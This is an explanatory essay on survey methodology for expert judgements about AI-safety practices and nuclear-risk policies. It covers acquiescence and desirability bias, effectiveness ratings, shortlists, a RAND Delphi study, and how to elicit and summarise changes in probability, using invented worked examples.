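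### Agreeing by habit, or to look responsible

Some survey respondents agree with whatever statement they are shown, which researchers call acquiescence. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, reports evidence of acquiescence in agree–disagree scales and says that these scales take a lot of mental effort to answer. It also cites several studies in which item-specific questions gave better measurements. These questions ask about the subject directly, such as how good or bad your health is, instead of whether you agree that your health is good. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) notes that the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, had recently adopted item-specific questions. The equivalent for AI practices would be to ask how effective an audit is instead of whether labs should commission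 one.

Experts may be less prone to acquiescence than the general public. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of attitudes to family and gender roles across Europe, cites research that found more acquiescence among older people and less educated people. It also says acquiescence can come from an agreeable personality combined with a taxing questionnaire. The 2023 respondents were highly educated, but rating up to fifty statements in a row is at least a little taxing.

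The survey cannot measure habitual agreement directly, because agreeing with any of its fifty statements meant favouring more precaution. A cautious expert and a habitual agreer would therefore give the same answers. Some statements could be reversed, for example "AGI labs may deploy powerful models without a third-party audit", but *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that this is almost never a good way to deal with biased answers. Another option is to give opposite statements to different people, as the polling company YouGov did in an experiment on whether the United Kingdom should leave the European Convention on Human Rights or remain in it. But with only 51 experts, each version would have had about 25 respondents, too few to detect anything except a large effect.

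Indirect evidence suggests that habit was not the main cause of the agreement. In the 2023 survey, thirteen people answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management rather than agreeing. The statement on information security standards had similar wording, yet its mean was 1.48, compared with 1.00 for enterprise risk management. In the 2024 survey on thresholds, experts using the same scale firmly rejected the idea that companies alone should set them. The respondents evidently read the statements and were willing to disagree. Habit may still have raised all the averages somewhat, but there is no way to tell by how much.

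Experts may also agree with a practice because they want to look responsible. Few people working on AI safety would want to be the one who opposed risk assessments. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* distinguishes a response style, a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the content, from a response set, which depends on the content. The best-known response set is social desirability, where people give the answer that sounds good instead of the true one.

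Schuett and colleagues reduced this pressure by collecting names in a separate form, so that nobody could link them to answers. This protected individuals, but lab staff still had a reason to care about their group's reputation, since they knew the survey asked where they worked and could expect a headline about what people at AI companies think. Agreeing also did not commit them to anything. But they gave only lukewarm support to notifying a state actor before deployment, which would be odd if they were trying to look responsible. It seems more likely that most of them said what they thought, at least about the practices they had reservations about.

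### What the ratings do reveal

The ratings are good evidence that the experts found the practices acceptable. People from labs, universities and civil society supported audits about equally strongly, so someone drafting an audit standard in 2023 could reasonably assume that experts like these would not oppose audits in principle. They might still have disagreed about the details, especially who pays and who gets access.

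None of the 51 respondents disagreed with seven of the practices, including risk assessments, capability evaluations, safety restrictions, checking customers' identities before giving them access to powerful models, and having a significant fraction of staff work on safety. Some people in a larger group could still disagree. If the respondents had been a random sample of that group, the Wilson method would put the upper limit on the share who disagree at about 7%.

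The statements that some experts disagreed with may be more useful to a negotiator than the unanimous ones. Seven of the 51 respondents disagreed with the statement on open-sourcing, and seven disagreed with treating a major update like a new model. At least 80% of respondents supported each statement, so a reader who sees only the headline percentages would miss that about one expert in seven was opposed. A standards body that adopts either practice should expect objections and try to find out what they are.

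"I don't know" answers show where people need more information. Eight of 36 respondents chose this answer for the statement on notifying parties whom a model will harm, and seven of 51 chose it for the statement on information security standards. The researchers attribute those seven answers to the examples named in the statement, which respondents may not have recognised. "I don't know" answers are a reason to explain a practice better and shouldn't count as evidence that it is ineffective.

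Finally, the ratings are weak evidence that experts expect the practices to do more good than harm. This is informative because safety practices can backfire. For instance, a company might release a model it would otherwise have held back because a shallow audit found nothing wrong. An expert who expected audits to usually have this result would need some other strong reason to endorse them.

How strong the evidence is depends on a number that nobody has measured. Let q be the share of experts who expect a practice to reduce risk. Suppose that 99% of them agree with it, and that a share b of the remaining experts agree anyway, for reasons such as transparency. Then

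share who agree = 0.99 × q + b × (1 − q)

Suppose 99% of the experts who expect a practice to reduce risk agree with it. If 60% of the other experts also agree, an overall agreement of 98% means that about 97% of all the experts expect the practice to reduce risk. If 97% of the others agree, the same 98% means that only half of all the experts expect this. Agreement among the others could easily be high for an inexpensive practice that also improves transparency.

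Endorsements of expensive practices are therefore more informative, provided there are few other reasons to support them. One statement said that labs' information security should grow with the capabilities of their models and eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. That would be costly and inconvenient for staff, and it does little for fairness or openness. Forty-five of the 51 respondents agreed with it, and lab staff gave it a mean score of 1.28. This is lower than the score for audits, but it may be better evidence that the experts expected a real reduction in risk. They could have expected a reduction of anything from a fraction of a percentage point upwards, depending on how much they thought a catastrophe mattered and what they thought the security would cost.

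## Rating effectiveness and choosing a shortlist

An expert may endorse a practice because it is cheap or fair, not only because it makes AI safer. Researchers can exclude some of these other reasons by asking directly whether the practice would reduce a risk. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts how strongly they agreed that each of 27 measures for AI developers "would effectively reduce" a particular risk. An answer to this kind of question is an effectiveness rating. The scale is much the same as in the 2023 agreement survey, but experts are now rating a claim about what a measure would do. An expert who thinks that audits work but cost far too much should therefore still agree.

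### Four risks and 27 measures

The four risks came from the European Union's AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks). They were disruptions to critical sectors (such as electricity supply), negative effects on democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts, and 76 took part. This was also a purposive sample, but only 6 respondents came from industry, while 31 were academics and 30 worked for non-profits. In the 2023 survey, about half the respondents worked at AI labs. The researchers chose measures from the literature using criteria such as a plausible link to lower risk or a record of success in related fields, so many weak ideas had probably been excluded before the experts saw the list.

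Respondents could choose one of the five usual answers, or they could answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". They had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Without this instruction in 2023, one expert could have pictured a two-week audit and another an audit with the power to block a release. The new instruction doesn't specify an audit in detail either, but it meant that everyone had to picture one that was done well.

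The 76 experts rated the measures against all four risks, including risks outside their own fields. Of these experts, 29 specialised in AI safety, but only 12 in CBRN risks and 8 in critical infrastructure. The percentages for each risk combine everyone's answers, so the figures for CBRN risks come mainly from people who specialise in other fields.

### Results for each risk

For eight of the 27 measures, the table shows the percentage of the 76 experts who somewhat or strongly agreed that the measure would effectively reduce each risk.

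| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 |
| Third-party model audits before deployment | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 |
| Capability restrictions | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 |
| Advanced information security | 63 | 49 | 66 | 36 |
| Staged deployment | 59 | 51 | 62 | 58 |
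| Data curation | 51 | 41 | 71 | 66 |
| Unlearning techniques | 37 | 16 | 50 | 26 |

Incident reporting, in which companies disclose accidents, near misses and security threats, had the most agreement for three of the four risks. For the fourth, bias, it came behind five other measures, including audits and risk assessments. Giving vetted outside researchers advanced access to models had the most agreement for bias (80%). Unlearning techniques, which are meant to remove knowledge from a model after training, came last or close to last for every risk.

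Strong agreement was less common in these ratings than in the 2023 survey. In 2023, 84% of respondents strongly agreed that labs should commission model audits. In this survey, between 29% and 46% strongly agreed that audits would be effective, depending on the risk. The two surveys had different respondents, so the change in the question may not explain the whole gap. But no measure received more than 58% strong agreement for any risk, so the ratings had room to differ between measures.

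Some of those differences depend on which answers a reader counts. For critical sectors, 79% of the experts agreed that audits would be effective, and 72% agreed that capability restrictions would be. Counting only "strongly agree" reverses the order, with 47% for capability restrictions and 34% for audits.

Uuk and colleagues also report that at least 91% of experts judged each measure technically feasible, but this figure is better described as the share who did not call a measure infeasible. The survey had no separate feasibility rating. Experts could object only by choosing "not feasible" instead of rating the measure's effectiveness. Thirty per cent answered "I don't know" about unlearning for critical sectors, so the 91% must include people who expressed no view on whether that technique was feasible.

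### What naming the risk adds

Asking experts about specific risks shows where they expect a measure to help. Three-quarters of the experts thought capability restrictions would reduce CBRN risks, but only a third thought they would reduce bias. This makes sense because a model that can't help design a pathogen may still treat job applicants unfairly. Asking experts only whether companies should restrict capabilities would miss this difference, and a regulator who used their answers to address discrimination could easily choose the wrong measure.

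The comparison also largely avoids the problem of habitual agreement. The same 76 people rated capability restrictions against both risks, so anyone who ticks "agree" by habit would have done so both times. This might raise both figures, but it can't explain the 42-percentage-point gap between them.

The ratings still give no size for the reduction, because "effectively" has no fixed meaning. Suppose that an expert agrees whenever

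r > e

where r is again the reduction she expects, in percentage points, and e is the smallest reduction that she would call effective. Naming the risk and asking about effectiveness should take cost and fairness out of her answer, which is a real improvement on an endorsement. But nobody asked her for e.

An expert who expects a practice to reduce risk more can still rate it as less effective. For example, two experts might both put the probability of a CBRN catastrophe at 4%. One expects audits to lower it to 3.8% and agrees that they are effective, because she counts any real reduction. The other expects audits to lower it to 2%, a reduction ten times as large, but answers "neither agree nor disagree" because he reserves "effective" for measures that nearly eliminate a danger.

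The rating also leaves out the baseline, the deadline and the severity of the harm. A disruption to a critical sector could be an hour without electricity in one town or a month without it across a country. Audits got 79% agreement for both critical sectors and bias, but this doesn't mean they would prevent equal amounts of harm in the two areas, or even reduce the two risks by the same proportion.

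Uuk and colleagues instructed experts to assume good implementation so that the answers would reflect each measure's inherent value rather than the difficulty of enforcing it, but they also list this assumption among the study's limitations. Real audits may be shallow, and real regulators may lack staff, so the effectiveness ratings describe measures working close to their best.

Some experts seem to have found it hard to set those difficulties aside. The survey collected about 120 pages of written comments, which the researchers analysed by hand with help from the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.5. In comments on audits, experts mentioned the lack of standard evaluation methods and the need for independent auditors. Several warned that the value of a risk assessment depends heavily on who conducts it, since a company that wants to release a model has a conflict of interest. We can't tell whether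 these experts lowered their ratings for such reasons or followed the instruction and raised their worries only in the comments. If some did one and some did the other, they were answering two different questions, and their ratings aren't directly comparable.

### Choosing ten measures

In a second task, each expert chose the combination of ten measures they thought would most effectively reduce systemic risks from general-purpose AI. This forced choice prevents a ceiling effect, because even an expert who thinks all 27 measures are excellent has to leave out 17.

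Almost two-thirds of the experts included third-party audits in their shortlists of ten. Incident reporting and pre-deployment risk assessments were also among the most frequent choices. Uuk and colleagues single out these three because more than 60% of experts rated them effective for every risk and more than 40% shortlisted them.

If every expert chose exactly ten of the 27 measures, an average of 37% of experts would choose each measure, whatever they believed. If the 76 experts chose at random, a typical measure's share would be 5 or 6 percentage points above or below that average. A share just over 40% could therefore easily occur by chance. Chance would not explain the share of almost two-thirds for audits, which the experts clearly favoured over most of the list.

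Some measures changed rank between the two tasks. Prohibiting high-stakes applications ranked higher on the shortlists than in the ratings, and the two measures that give vetted researchers access to models ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts consider the prohibition more effective when other measures accompany it. The change could also reflect how strongly experts agreed. For CBRN risks, a smaller share agreed that a prohibition would be effective than agreed that staged deployment would be (55% against 62%), but a slightly larger share strongly agreed (34% against 32%). Experts who only mildly agree that a measure is effective raise its percentage in the ratings, but they may not include it on a shortlist of ten.

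Overlap between measures could explain why the access measures fell. An expert who values outside scrutiny might rate audits and both forms of researcher access as effective, but decide that one or two are enough for a shortlist. Each measure can then appear on few shortlists even if most experts want at least one of them. The researchers could check this by publishing how often experts chose each pair of measures together.

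A shortlist share does contain some information about order. For any two measures A and B,

share choosing A − share choosing B = share choosing A but not B − share choosing B but not A

If a larger share of experts chose audits than safety drills, then among the experts who chose only one of the two, more chose audits. Experts who chose both or neither don't reveal which they prefer.

The shares don't measure how much people expect risk to fall. In a smaller example, everyone in a group has the same expectations and must choose two of three measures. The table gives the expected reduction in risk, in percentage points, for three such groups, using invented numbers.

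| Group | Audits | Incident reporting | Safety drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In every group, audits and incident reporting get 100% and safety drills get 0%. But group A thinks safety drills are nearly as effective as the others, group B thinks they are almost worthless, and group C thinks nothing on the list has much effect.

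When experts disagree, ranking measures by the share of experts who choose them can give a different order from ranking them by average expected risk reduction. Suppose that 100 experts each choose one measure, either audits or information security. Sixty of them expect audits to reduce the risk by 1 point and security by 0.9. The other 40 expect 0.5 from audits and 8 from security. Sixty experts therefore choose audits and 40 choose security, although the average expected reduction is 0.8 points for audits and 3.74 for security. The rankings differ because a shortlist records which measure each expert prefers, but not how much more she expects it to reduce the risk.

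### A Delphi study that put mandatory audits near the bottom

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) came to a much more pessimistic conclusion about compulsory measures. In this Delphi study for RAND, an American research organisation, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds between January and February 2025.

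The experts mainly rated desirability and feasibility. A desirability rating is much like an endorsement rating. The experts considered most of the categories uncertain on both measures, and they became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories as the rounds went on. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. A new administration was taking office during the study, which may have contributed to their pessimism.

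The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were among the least promising. A few months earlier, the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues had put audits near the top of their list.

The two results are compatible because respondents answered different questions. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law already required audits and that a competent regulator oversaw them. Romanosky and colleagues included the feasibility of such a law in their question. The surveys also used "feasible" differently. In the earlier survey, a measure was infeasible if scientists and engineers didn't yet understand it well enough to implement it reliably. By that definition, a law requiring audits can be feasible even if it has no chance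 of passing Congress.

A rough calculation shows how both groups could be right. If a measure does nothing unless someone adopts it, then

expected reduction = probability of adoption × reduction if adopted

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mandatory audits would reduce the risk by 4 percentage points but have a 5% chance of adoption, while voluntary standards would reduce it by only 0.5 points but have a 60% chance. The expected reduction is then 0.2 points for audits and 0.3 for voluntary standards, even though audits would be eight times as effective once in place. The samples also differed in nationality and profession, so the wording may not explain all of the disagreement.

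According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short summary of the RAND study, the experts also rated effectiveness by whose behaviour a measure was meant to change. The averages were 3.3 for AI developers, 3.0 for users without bad intentions and 2.3 for malicious users. The summary gives the number of experts as 16 instead of 24, so these figures need checking against the full report. If they are correct, a policy might make developers more careful but do little to stop a determined attacker, a difference that a single effectiveness rating would miss.

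A 2026 paper that Nicholas Diakopoulos co-wrote proposes collecting judgements about cost and effectiveness separately. Participants evaluate policies, experts assess what the policies would cost to implement, and a large language model assesses how far each policy would be perceived to mitigate a specified harm. Readers can then see whether a policy scores badly because it is expensive or because it seems ineffective. The model's assessment is still a judgement about perceived benefit, not a measurement of the harm that the policy would prevent.

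### Rating what to fund

Funders have used similar surveys to decide where to spend money. *Expert Survey*, the 2025 study of technical research areas, defined "importance" as agreement that solving an area's main problems and using the solutions would "significantly reduce" the risk of severe harm from AI. It defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage, so its respondents had a clearer picture of the harm than those who rated "disruptions of critical sectors". But "significantly" is as vague as "effectively" about the size of the reduction.

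"Tractability" meant agreement that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying importance by tractability resembles an expected-value calculation, but the ratings don't measure the benefit of success or the chance of achieving it. The result also depends on how the researchers number the answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, an area with 5 for importance and 2 for tractability has a promise score of 10, while an area with 3 for both scores 9. If the same answers are numbered from 0 to 4, both areas score 4.

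The sample was also small for a list of 105 areas. The researchers invited 515 people, and the 53 who answered rated only the areas they knew, so each area received about five assessments on average. The top-ranked area, the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored a perfect 5.00 for importance, but only three people rated it. Monitoring AI agents scored 4.67 from nine people. One more middling rating for the top area could have reversed that order.

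Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked more directly about funding. In October and November 2022, the think tank invited 229 people with knowledge of AI governance, particularly its long-term effects, and 107 responded. The survey asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a single project. Rethink Priorities gives an example from global health, developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

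How experts feel about funding a goal depends on what is already being done as well as on how much the goal matters. An expert might think that audits would greatly reduce risk but feel lukewarm about funding them because other donors already do. Another might favour a less important goal that nobody is funding. Both answers could help a funder choose the next grant, but a regulator can't use them to determine which practice reduces risk the most. The survey also took place before the release of ChatGPT, and one of its authors later noted that the release and other events had greatly changed the work to be done.

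The same questionnaire asked respondents to estimate the overall risk of existential catastrophe from AI, but not the risk with and without progress on each goal. If a respondent put the risk at 20% and was enthusiastic about a particular goal, those answers don't show whether she thought achieving it would lower the risk to 19.9% or to 15%.

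## How experts are asked for a change in probability

Once an expert has estimated the overall risk, researchers need to ask her only one more question to get a risk shift. But her answer depends heavily on how they word that question, and a group's result depends on how they combine the answers.

### The procedure

Researchers start by defining the harm, the deadline and the measure. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons that kill more than 10 million people within five years, and asked how probable one was by 2045. A definition should be precise enough for an outsider to judge afterwards whether the event happened. The description of the measure should be just as precise, stating who has to do what and by when.

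Each expert then gives two probabilities of the harm, usually the baseline first and then the probability with the measure in place. The harm and the deadline stay the same, as does everything else that the measure doesn't change. The same expert should answer both questions. If one group estimated the baseline and another estimated the risk with the measure, a difference might only mean that the first group was more pessimistic.

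Next, the experts write down their reasons. The median participant in the nuclear study spent nine hours on its two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words, while the median respondent to the 2023 agreement survey finished in 11 minutes. Written reasons help researchers check whether an expert answered the intended question. For example, she may have lowered her estimate because a country that passes an audit law probably takes AI risk seriously, rather than because she expects the law itself to reduce the risk.

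The experts can then revise their answers, either after reading one another's reasons, as in a Delphi study, or to correct contradictions in their own answers. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), another FRI study, included a check for such contradictions in a survey about AI and human extinction. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an event is 20% likely, and that extinction is 10% likely if the event happens. Her overall probability of extinction must then be at least 2%, because that path alone contributes 0.20 × 0.10. If she had entered 1%, the survey would have prompted her to revise.

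Such contradictions are common even among careful people. In their first survey, Williams and colleagues asked for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe overall, if a certain event happened, and if it didn't. The overall figure has to lie between the other two, since the event must either happen or not. The researchers removed answers that broke this rule or conflicted with participants' written reasons. Fewer than 5% of the forecasts were removed, but 50 of the 151 participants had at least one removed.

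Finally, the researchers subtract one probability from the other for each expert and then combine the results. Reversing the order can give a very different figure.

### Asking for the fall directly

A survey can ask experts directly how much a practice would reduce the risk, instead of asking for the probability with and without the practice and subtracting. An expert may have a clearer idea of the change than of either probability. She might not know whether the risk of catastrophe is 2% or 20%, yet feel fairly sure that audits would prevent about one catastrophe in ten. The direct question also picks up small effects. If she thinks audits would lower a 10% risk to 9.8% and is asked for both probabilities, she may well write 10% each time and appear to expect no effect.

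Subtraction can also magnify errors. Suppose that each of her two answers typically misses her considered opinion by σ percentage points, and that ρ is the correlation between the two errors. Then

typical error in the difference = σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If each answer has a typical error (σ) of 1 point and the errors are unrelated, the difference between the answers is typically off by 1.4 points, which could hide a real shift of 1 point. If the correlation between the errors (ρ) is 0.9, the difference is typically off by only about 0.45 points, because most of the error affects both answers and cancels. This is another reason to ask the same person both questions, preferably in one sitting.

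But asking experts directly how much a risk would fall has worse problems. Those who think it would rise have no way to say so. In the nuclear study, 8% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters thought that one proposed policy would raise the risk. The unit is also ambiguous. An expert with a baseline of 20% who answers "10%" may mean a fall to 18% or to 10%. And if she isn't asked for her baseline, nobody will notice if she claims a fall of 5 percentage points from a risk she would have put at 3%.

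A sensible compromise is to ask for the probability both with and without the measure, then show the expert the reduction they imply: "You expect the measure to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, which is a fifth of the total. Is that what you meant?" She can then correct whichever number looks wrong.

### Five experts and four summaries

Suppose five experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 without and with an audit requirement. All the numbers are invented.

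| Expert | Without audits | With audits | Reduction (pp) | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 50% |
| B | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 | 10% |
| C | 10% | 4% | 6 | 60% |
| D | 20% | 19% | 1 | 5% |
| E | 40% | 30% | 10 | 25% |

A newspaper could correctly summarize this table by reporting that audits would cut the risk by 5.5 percentage points, by 3.6 points, by 1 point, or by a quarter.

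The 5.5-point figure is the difference between the median answer without audits (10%) and the median answer with them (4.5%). But the 10% comes from expert C and the 4.5% from expert B, so the subtraction compares two people who already disagree about the risk without audits. None of the five experts expects a reduction of 5.5 points, and three expect 1 point or less. The figure measures only how the group's median forecast would change.

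The median difference, found by calculating each expert's reduction and taking the middle of the five, is 1 point. At least half the group therefore expects a reduction of 1 point or more, and at least half expects 1 point or less. An extreme answer has little influence on the median, which would still be 1 if expert E had expected a reduction of 2 points instead of 10.

E accounts for 10 of the 18 points in the total, so the lower answer from E would reduce the mean difference from 3.6 points to 2. The mean is still the right summary for someone who has to weigh the benefit of audits against their cost and considers each expert equally likely to be right. If E is right, the benefit is very large, and a cost–benefit calculation should include that possibility. Averaging before subtracting gives the same mean difference of 3.6 points, since the average is 15.2% without audits and 11.6% with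 them.

The median relative reduction is 25%, meaning the middle expert thinks audits would remove a quarter of the risk. Relative reductions let us compare experts whose baselines are far apart. Experts A and B both expect a reduction of half a percentage point, but this is half of the risk for A and only a tenth for B. However, a relative reduction means little without the baseline.

Multiplying the median relative cut by the median baseline here gives 25% of 10%, or 2.5 points, which matches none of the other four figures. Publishing every expert's pair of answers avoids this problem, because readers can then calculate the summary they need.

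### The nuclear study, policy by policy

FRI ran the nuclear study with Open Nuclear Network, a programme that works to reduce nuclear risk. The study recruited 41 superforecasters and 110 experts, each with at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The first survey ran from March to May 2024 and covered events that might lead to catastrophe. Three people dropped out before the second survey, which ran from June to August.

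The median expert put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. In the second survey, participants estimated how each of several policies would change their forecast. Everyone considered the same six general policies:

- a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states in a crisis
- "failsafe reviews", in which each of these states looks for ways it might launch a weapon by accident or mistake
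- a joint framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses
- ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests
- a treaty to stop producing material for bombs
- an end to the US president's sole authority to order a launch

The table gives the median reductions that Williams and colleagues report.

| Policy | Experts: relative cut | Experts: pp | Superforecasters: relative cut | Superforecasters: pp |
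|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 25% | 0.85 | 15% | 0.1 |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 0.5 | 10% | 0.1 |
| AI framework and moratorium | 20% | 0.5 | 7% | 0.04 |
| Test ban | 10% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.01 |
| End of sole authority | 10% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.02 |
| Bomb material treaty | 9% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.01 |
| All six together | 50% | 2 | 42% | 0.3 |

The choice of summary matters as much here as it did for the five invented experts. Nine per cent of the experts' 5% baseline is 0.45 percentage points, but their median reduction for the bomb material treaty was 0.01 points, 45 times smaller. Because 42% of the experts expected this treaty to change nothing, the median falls among the smallest non-zero reductions in percentage points, which tend to come from people with very low baselines. Campaigners for and against the treaty could therefore each quote a figure that suits them from the same answers.

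Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the size of the risk than about the policies' effects. The median expert's baseline estimate was five times the median superforecaster's. But when the researchers averaged the relative reductions each person expected from five of the policies (excluding sole authority), the median was 25% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. People who disagree about the size of a risk may therefore still roughly agree about what share of it a policy would remove.

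The last row shows why researchers should ask about packages separately. Relative cuts don't add, because each policy acts only on the risk that the others leave. Adding the experts' six cuts would give 94%, but multiplying the remaining shares (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.91) gives about 0.35, or a cut of 65%. The median expert expected only 50% from the package, perhaps because some of the policies would prevent the same wars. For superforecasters, the multiplication gives a cut of 36%, a little less than the 42% they expected. These comparisons are rough, since a product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

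Williams and colleagues compared each policy with the participant's ordinary forecast, which isn't quite a baseline as defined here. An ordinary forecast already allows for some chance that governments will adopt the policy anyway. If a is that chance, and adoption tells the expert nothing else about the world, then

reduction from the baseline = reduction from the ordinary forecast / (1 − a)

An expert might give an ordinary forecast of 5% and a forecast of 3.75% with a crisis network, a reduction of 1.25 percentage points. The true baseline is her forecast without the network. If she gives the network a 15% chance of adoption, the reduction from that baseline is 1.47 points, which is only slightly larger. If she thinks adoption is 80% likely, it is 6.25 points. Researchers can therefore use ordinary forecasts as the baseline only for policies that are unlikely to be adopted.

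The study separated a policy's effect from its chance of adoption, which the RAND study of mandatory audits did not do. Participants estimated each policy's chance of adoption in a separate question, and again assuming a non-profit received $500 million to promote it. The median expert gave the crisis network a 15% chance of adoption without the money and 25% with it.

Participants also ranked the policies by how much they would like to see each implemented, which is close to an endorsement. Experts ranked the test ban slightly above the AI framework (average ranks of 4.3 and 4.6 out of nine, where 1 is best), although the median expert expected the framework to cut the risk twice as much in relative terms. The gap is small, but it suggests that the experts cared about something besides the probability of catastrophe. They also ranked the same policies for funding, with instructions to consider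 each policy's effects, its chance of adoption and the difference money would make. In that ranking, they put the AI framework well ahead of the test ban (3.6 against 4.7).

The study has some weaknesses. Few participants had direct experience of Russia, China or the two Koreas, and most of the policies aimed at restraint, though some experts think stronger deterrence is safer. Williams and colleagues also caution against using the results to estimate cost-effectiveness. A nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people, and the survey's single threshold doesn't measure how much a policy would reduce the risk of those larger wars.

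### Supposing a policy and imposing one

If you read in a 2028 newspaper that your country had passed a strict audit law, you might lower your estimate of the risk partly because audits catch dangerous models and partly because you had learned that your government is careful. Only the first part of that reduction is an effect of the law.

The two can differ enormously. Suppose an expert thinks her country is equally likely to have a careful or a careless government, and holds these (invented) beliefs:

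| | Careful government | Careless government |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without audits | 4% | 16% |
| Risk with audits | 3.6% | 14.4% |
| Chance of passing an audit law | 80% | 20% |

In either case, audits remove a tenth of the risk. If the country had to adopt the law whatever its government was like, the risk would fall by 1 percentage point, from 10% (the average of 4% and 16%) to 9% (the average of 3.6% and 14.4%).

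Now suppose she merely learns whether the law passed. If it did, she should be 80% sure that the government is careful, and her estimate becomes 0.8 × 3.6% + 0.2 × 14.4%, or 5.76%. If it didn't, she should be 80% sure that the government is careless, and her estimate becomes 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 16%, or 13.6%. The difference is 7.84 points, nearly eight times the effect of the law. Both answers follow from the same beliefs, so she has made no mistake.

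The bias can also go the other way. Governments sometimes legislate only after a frightening accident, so a new law may be a sign of danger. If we swap the bottom row of the table, so that the country at higher risk is the one more likely to pass the law, the estimate is 12.24% with the law and 6.4% without it, and an effective law would appear to nearly double the risk.

Philosophers and statisticians distinguish between conditioning on a fact and intervening to make it true. In the usual notation, P(harm | law) is the probability of harm once we learn that the law exists, while P(harm | do(law)) is the probability of harm if somebody imposes the law from outside. A legislator deciding how to vote usually wants to know the second probability.

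Williams and colleagues handled this well in their second survey by telling participants to count only what a policy would cause. For example, participants were supposed to consider that an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia might leave fewer weapons available, but not that it would be a sign of better relations. The first survey did not have this instruction, because its purpose was to find out which events would change people's minds. In that survey, the median expert's forecast roughly tripled when experts supposed a conflict between Russia and the United States with more than 500 deaths in a year. The researchers warn against interpreting such changes as effects of the event.

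An instruction like this may not be enough, since most people rarely have to separate the effects of a policy from what they would learn from its adoption. Describing an external cause may help, such as a court ruling on a technicality that brings the audit law into force. Researchers could also give the instruction to only half of the experts. If both halves gave the same answers about a law whose adoption would clearly be news, the instruction probably wasn't working.

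### Vague measures, anchors and tiny numbers

Vaguely described measures cause the same problem here as in the agreement surveys, except that the answers look precise. To limit this problem, FRI gave participants a written description of each nuclear policy and a completion date. The crisis network, for instance, had to be encrypted and let leaders talk directly, and every nuclear-armed state had to participate actively. Even so, some participants pointed out that the quality of failsafe reviews could vary between states, and each had to guess how good a typical review would be.

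The obvious remedy is to describe the measure in more detail. For a measure that comes in several strengths, researchers can ask about two or three versions, such as a two-week audit and a six-month one, and see how much the estimates change. But detailed questions are harder to write and longer to read. McCaslin and colleagues turned vague ideas such as "major progress in interpretability" (understanding how an AI system works internally) into questions that someone could settle later. For each one, the question writers looked for cases that would satisfy the wording but not the intended meaning, or the reverse. They also had to consider how much text a forecaster could absorb.

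Another problem is anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just written down. An expert who starts with a baseline of 10% may say 9% with audits when she would have said 6% if asked about the world with audits first. This makes every measure look weaker than the experts think it is. Anchoring could account for some of the "no effect" answers in the nuclear study, since leaving a forecast unchanged takes the least effort, but many experts may have thought the policy useless.

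Researchers can measure anchoring by asking half the experts for the baseline first and the other half for the probability with the measure first. If the order makes a difference, they can report both results. They should also vary the order of the measures, because a generous estimate for the first can affect the rest. McCaslin and colleagues randomised the order of questions within each part of their survey and let forecasters review all their answers at the end. In a follow-up survey, they gave forecasters documents showing their own earlier answers. This helps people stay consistent but may also keep them at a number they would no longer choose. Asking for a fresh estimate before showing the old one would reduce that problem.

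Very small probabilities are hard to report on a form that accepts only whole percentages. The superforecasters in the McCaslin survey put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.25% on average. Someone with that view would have to enter 0% or 1%, and couldn't record the effect of a measure that halves the risk. Expressed as odds, halving 0.25% means going from 1 in 400 to 1 in 800, which most people can picture better than a fall of 0.125 percentage points. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* uses odds for a yearly nuclear risk of about 0.092%, or roughly 1 in 1,090.

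Better notation doesn't improve people's intuition about rare events. When Williams and colleagues asked experts for the probability that a nuclear weapon would go off by accident before 2030, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.01% to 10%, a thousandfold range. Some of this spread must be real disagreement, but probably few people can tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000 by intuition.

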